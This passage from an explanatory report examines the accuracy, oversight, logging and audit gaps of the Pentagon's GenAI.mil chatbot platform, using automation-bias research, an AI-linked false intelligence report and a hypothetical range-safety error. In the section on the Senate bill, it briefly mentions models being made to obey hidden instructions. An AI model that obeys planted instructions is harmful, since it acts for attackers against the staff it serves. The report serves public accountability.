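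The rate on GenAI.mil is probably much lower for most work. The journalists tested consumer products from mid-2025, which were weaker than today's, and news is a hard subject because it changes daily. Turning a supervisor's notes into an award recommendation gives a model fewer chances to be wrong. But the most common fault in the test was poor sourcing, at 31%, so a citation doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

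Better models don't remove the danger, because people check less when a tool is usually right. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence "automation bias". Ihsan Qazi and colleagues measured it in a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got sound advice, and they averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they averaged 73%.

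All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is different from writing a memo, but the result raises doubts about training, the Pentagon's main answer to worries about accuracy. The department promised in February that "comprehensive training" would continue for everyone, DefenseScoop reported. The sessions Emil Michael described in June lasted an hour.

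The other official response is human review. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything, and Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government sales, told Nextgov that the company pairs its tools with "meaningful human judgment" and accountability for high-stakes decisions. Both are sensible, but the trial suggests a reviewer who has already seen the model's answer isn't an independent check on it.

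Users can also ask a second model, as Lopez suggested. If Gemini and Grok give different leave limits, the user knows to look up the regulation. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may have learned from the same outdated web pages.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to CNN's four anonymous sources and says an analyst misidentified the cargo. Two members of Congress put more of the blame on the software, writing that officials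 discovered during the preparations that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that got the cargo wrong (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

Both versions can be true, since an analyst who accepts a chatbot's mistake is also responsible for it. No public account connects the chatbot to GenAI.mil. The review eventually caught the mistake, but only after the report had gone out and forces had started to act on it. People who receive a finished intelligence report reasonably assume somebody has checked it.

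The same letter cites a Bloomberg report that "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology" contributed to an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children. The letter mainly attacks President Trump's reported use of Grok, and it doesn't explain what the AI did in the strike or mention GenAI.mil.

### A mistake on a rifle range

Troops asked the same question about both rifle-range risk assessments and weather analyses for drone flights because they worried that errors in such paperwork could also hurt people.

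A sergeant organizing a Saturday range for forty soldiers might upload last year's risk worksheet and ask Gemini to update it. The draft could cover heat, hearing damage and accidental shots, with a precaution for each, but wrongly state that an ambulance can reach the firing line in ten minutes through the north gate. That was true last year, but the gate now closes on weekends and the other route takes 25 minutes.

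Three people have a chance to catch this:

| Person | What they check | Why they might miss the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The sergeant | The whole draft, before she uses it | The route looks right because it was right last year |
| The officer running the range | Whether the precautions are in place that day | The medic and radio are there, and nobody drives the route |
| The commander | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The form is complete and clearly written |

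On Saturday a soldier is shot in the leg, and the ambulance drives to a locked gate.

If this were a Marine unit, the Corps' January rules would hold the sergeant accountable because she had to verify the draft before using it. The commander would also be responsible, having accepted the risk on the unit's behalf. Investigators would probably treat the sergeant more leniently if she had phoned the range office and got a wrong answer than if she had never asked, but she could not blame Gemini in either case.

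The injured soldier would have few legal options. A 1950 Supreme Court decision generally bars service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, including training accidents. Google's terms with the Pentagon on liability for wrong answers don't appear to be public.

The rule makes it fairly clear who is to blame, at least for Marines. It is less good at preventing the accident, because it relies on the sergeant noticing one false sentence in an otherwise correct draft. The worksheet she uploaded was a real document from her own unit, so a citation to it would have made the error look more reliable.

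She would do better to list the hazards and confirm the ambulance route herself first, then ask Gemini what she had left out. That way the model could add to her list without replacing her judgment. The infantry corporal wrote his company's procedures in much the same way. He told DefenseScoop that AI "shouldn't be the only thing that's making the decisions", and that he would dislike seeing his leaders let it make their decisions.

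### Who keeps the conversation

After the accident, investigators would want to read the sergeant's conversation with Gemini. It would show that the error came from last year's worksheet, and whether Gemini's answers included a warning to confirm the route.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how long GenAI.mil keeps prompts and answers, or who may read them. Soon after the launch, some service members told DefenseScoop that unclear rules on logging and retention could lead to accidental exposure.

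Staff should at least assume that their conversations aren't private. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* addressed privacy on the older chatbot by pointing to the government's notice-and-consent warning, which users had to accept at login. The standard version of that warning on military computers says the government may monitor what users do.

Keeping every log forever would create a large store of spilled secrets and facts that could be combined to reveal more, but investigators would have nothing to examine if all the logs were deleted quickly. A reasonable rule would be to keep conversations that fed into an official decision and discard those used only to polish an email, though someone would have to sort them.

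Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee argued in their October letter that the law on presidential records already requires the White House to preserve its staff's AI prompts and the answers. A different law covers the Defense Department's records, so the argument doesn't settle what GenAI.mil must keep.

### Audits and proposals in Congress

The two bodies most likely to audit GenAI.mil are the Pentagon's own inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Neither appears to have published a review of it.

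The inspector general has taken up related issues. In November 2024, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that the CDAO was overdue on part of its work. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026), announced on June 29, will check whether officials have carried out the recommendations from that report and four others. All five reports date from before or shortly after the site's launch, and the announcement doesn't mention GenAI.mil. In March, the inspector general began a separate audit of whether contractors in "countries of concern" can get into the Pentagon's cloud systems (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). That audit bears on theft of stored data, but not on whether anyone checks a draft.

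GAO has less information. Its 2025 review of federal agencies' use of generative AI drew on the lists of AI uses that agencies must submit, and GAO noted that the Defense Department is exempt from that requirement. GAO's later report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI.

In May, a House subcommittee proposed closer supervision in its draft of the annual defense bill, including a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers incidents that arise from the "operation" of AI systems as well as from their development. Depending on the final definitions, the sergeant's locked gate might count as an incident. Another section would have the CDAO write a framework for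 quickly approving and governing models on the department's shared AI platforms, a description that closely fits GenAI.mil.

The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools look for sensitive data and check who can access it, so they could help with data spills and with folders that let a model combine too much information, but they wouldn't detect false answers.

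A bipartisan Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would set reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, which could include all three suppliers on GenAI.mil, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate.

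Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Her bill would help most with problems a vendor can see, such as a new way to make its model obey hidden instructions. But GenAI.mil's data is supposed to stay inside the government environment, so OpenAI may never learn that its model gave a soldier a wrong answer. The department would have to collect reports of wrong answers from its own staff.
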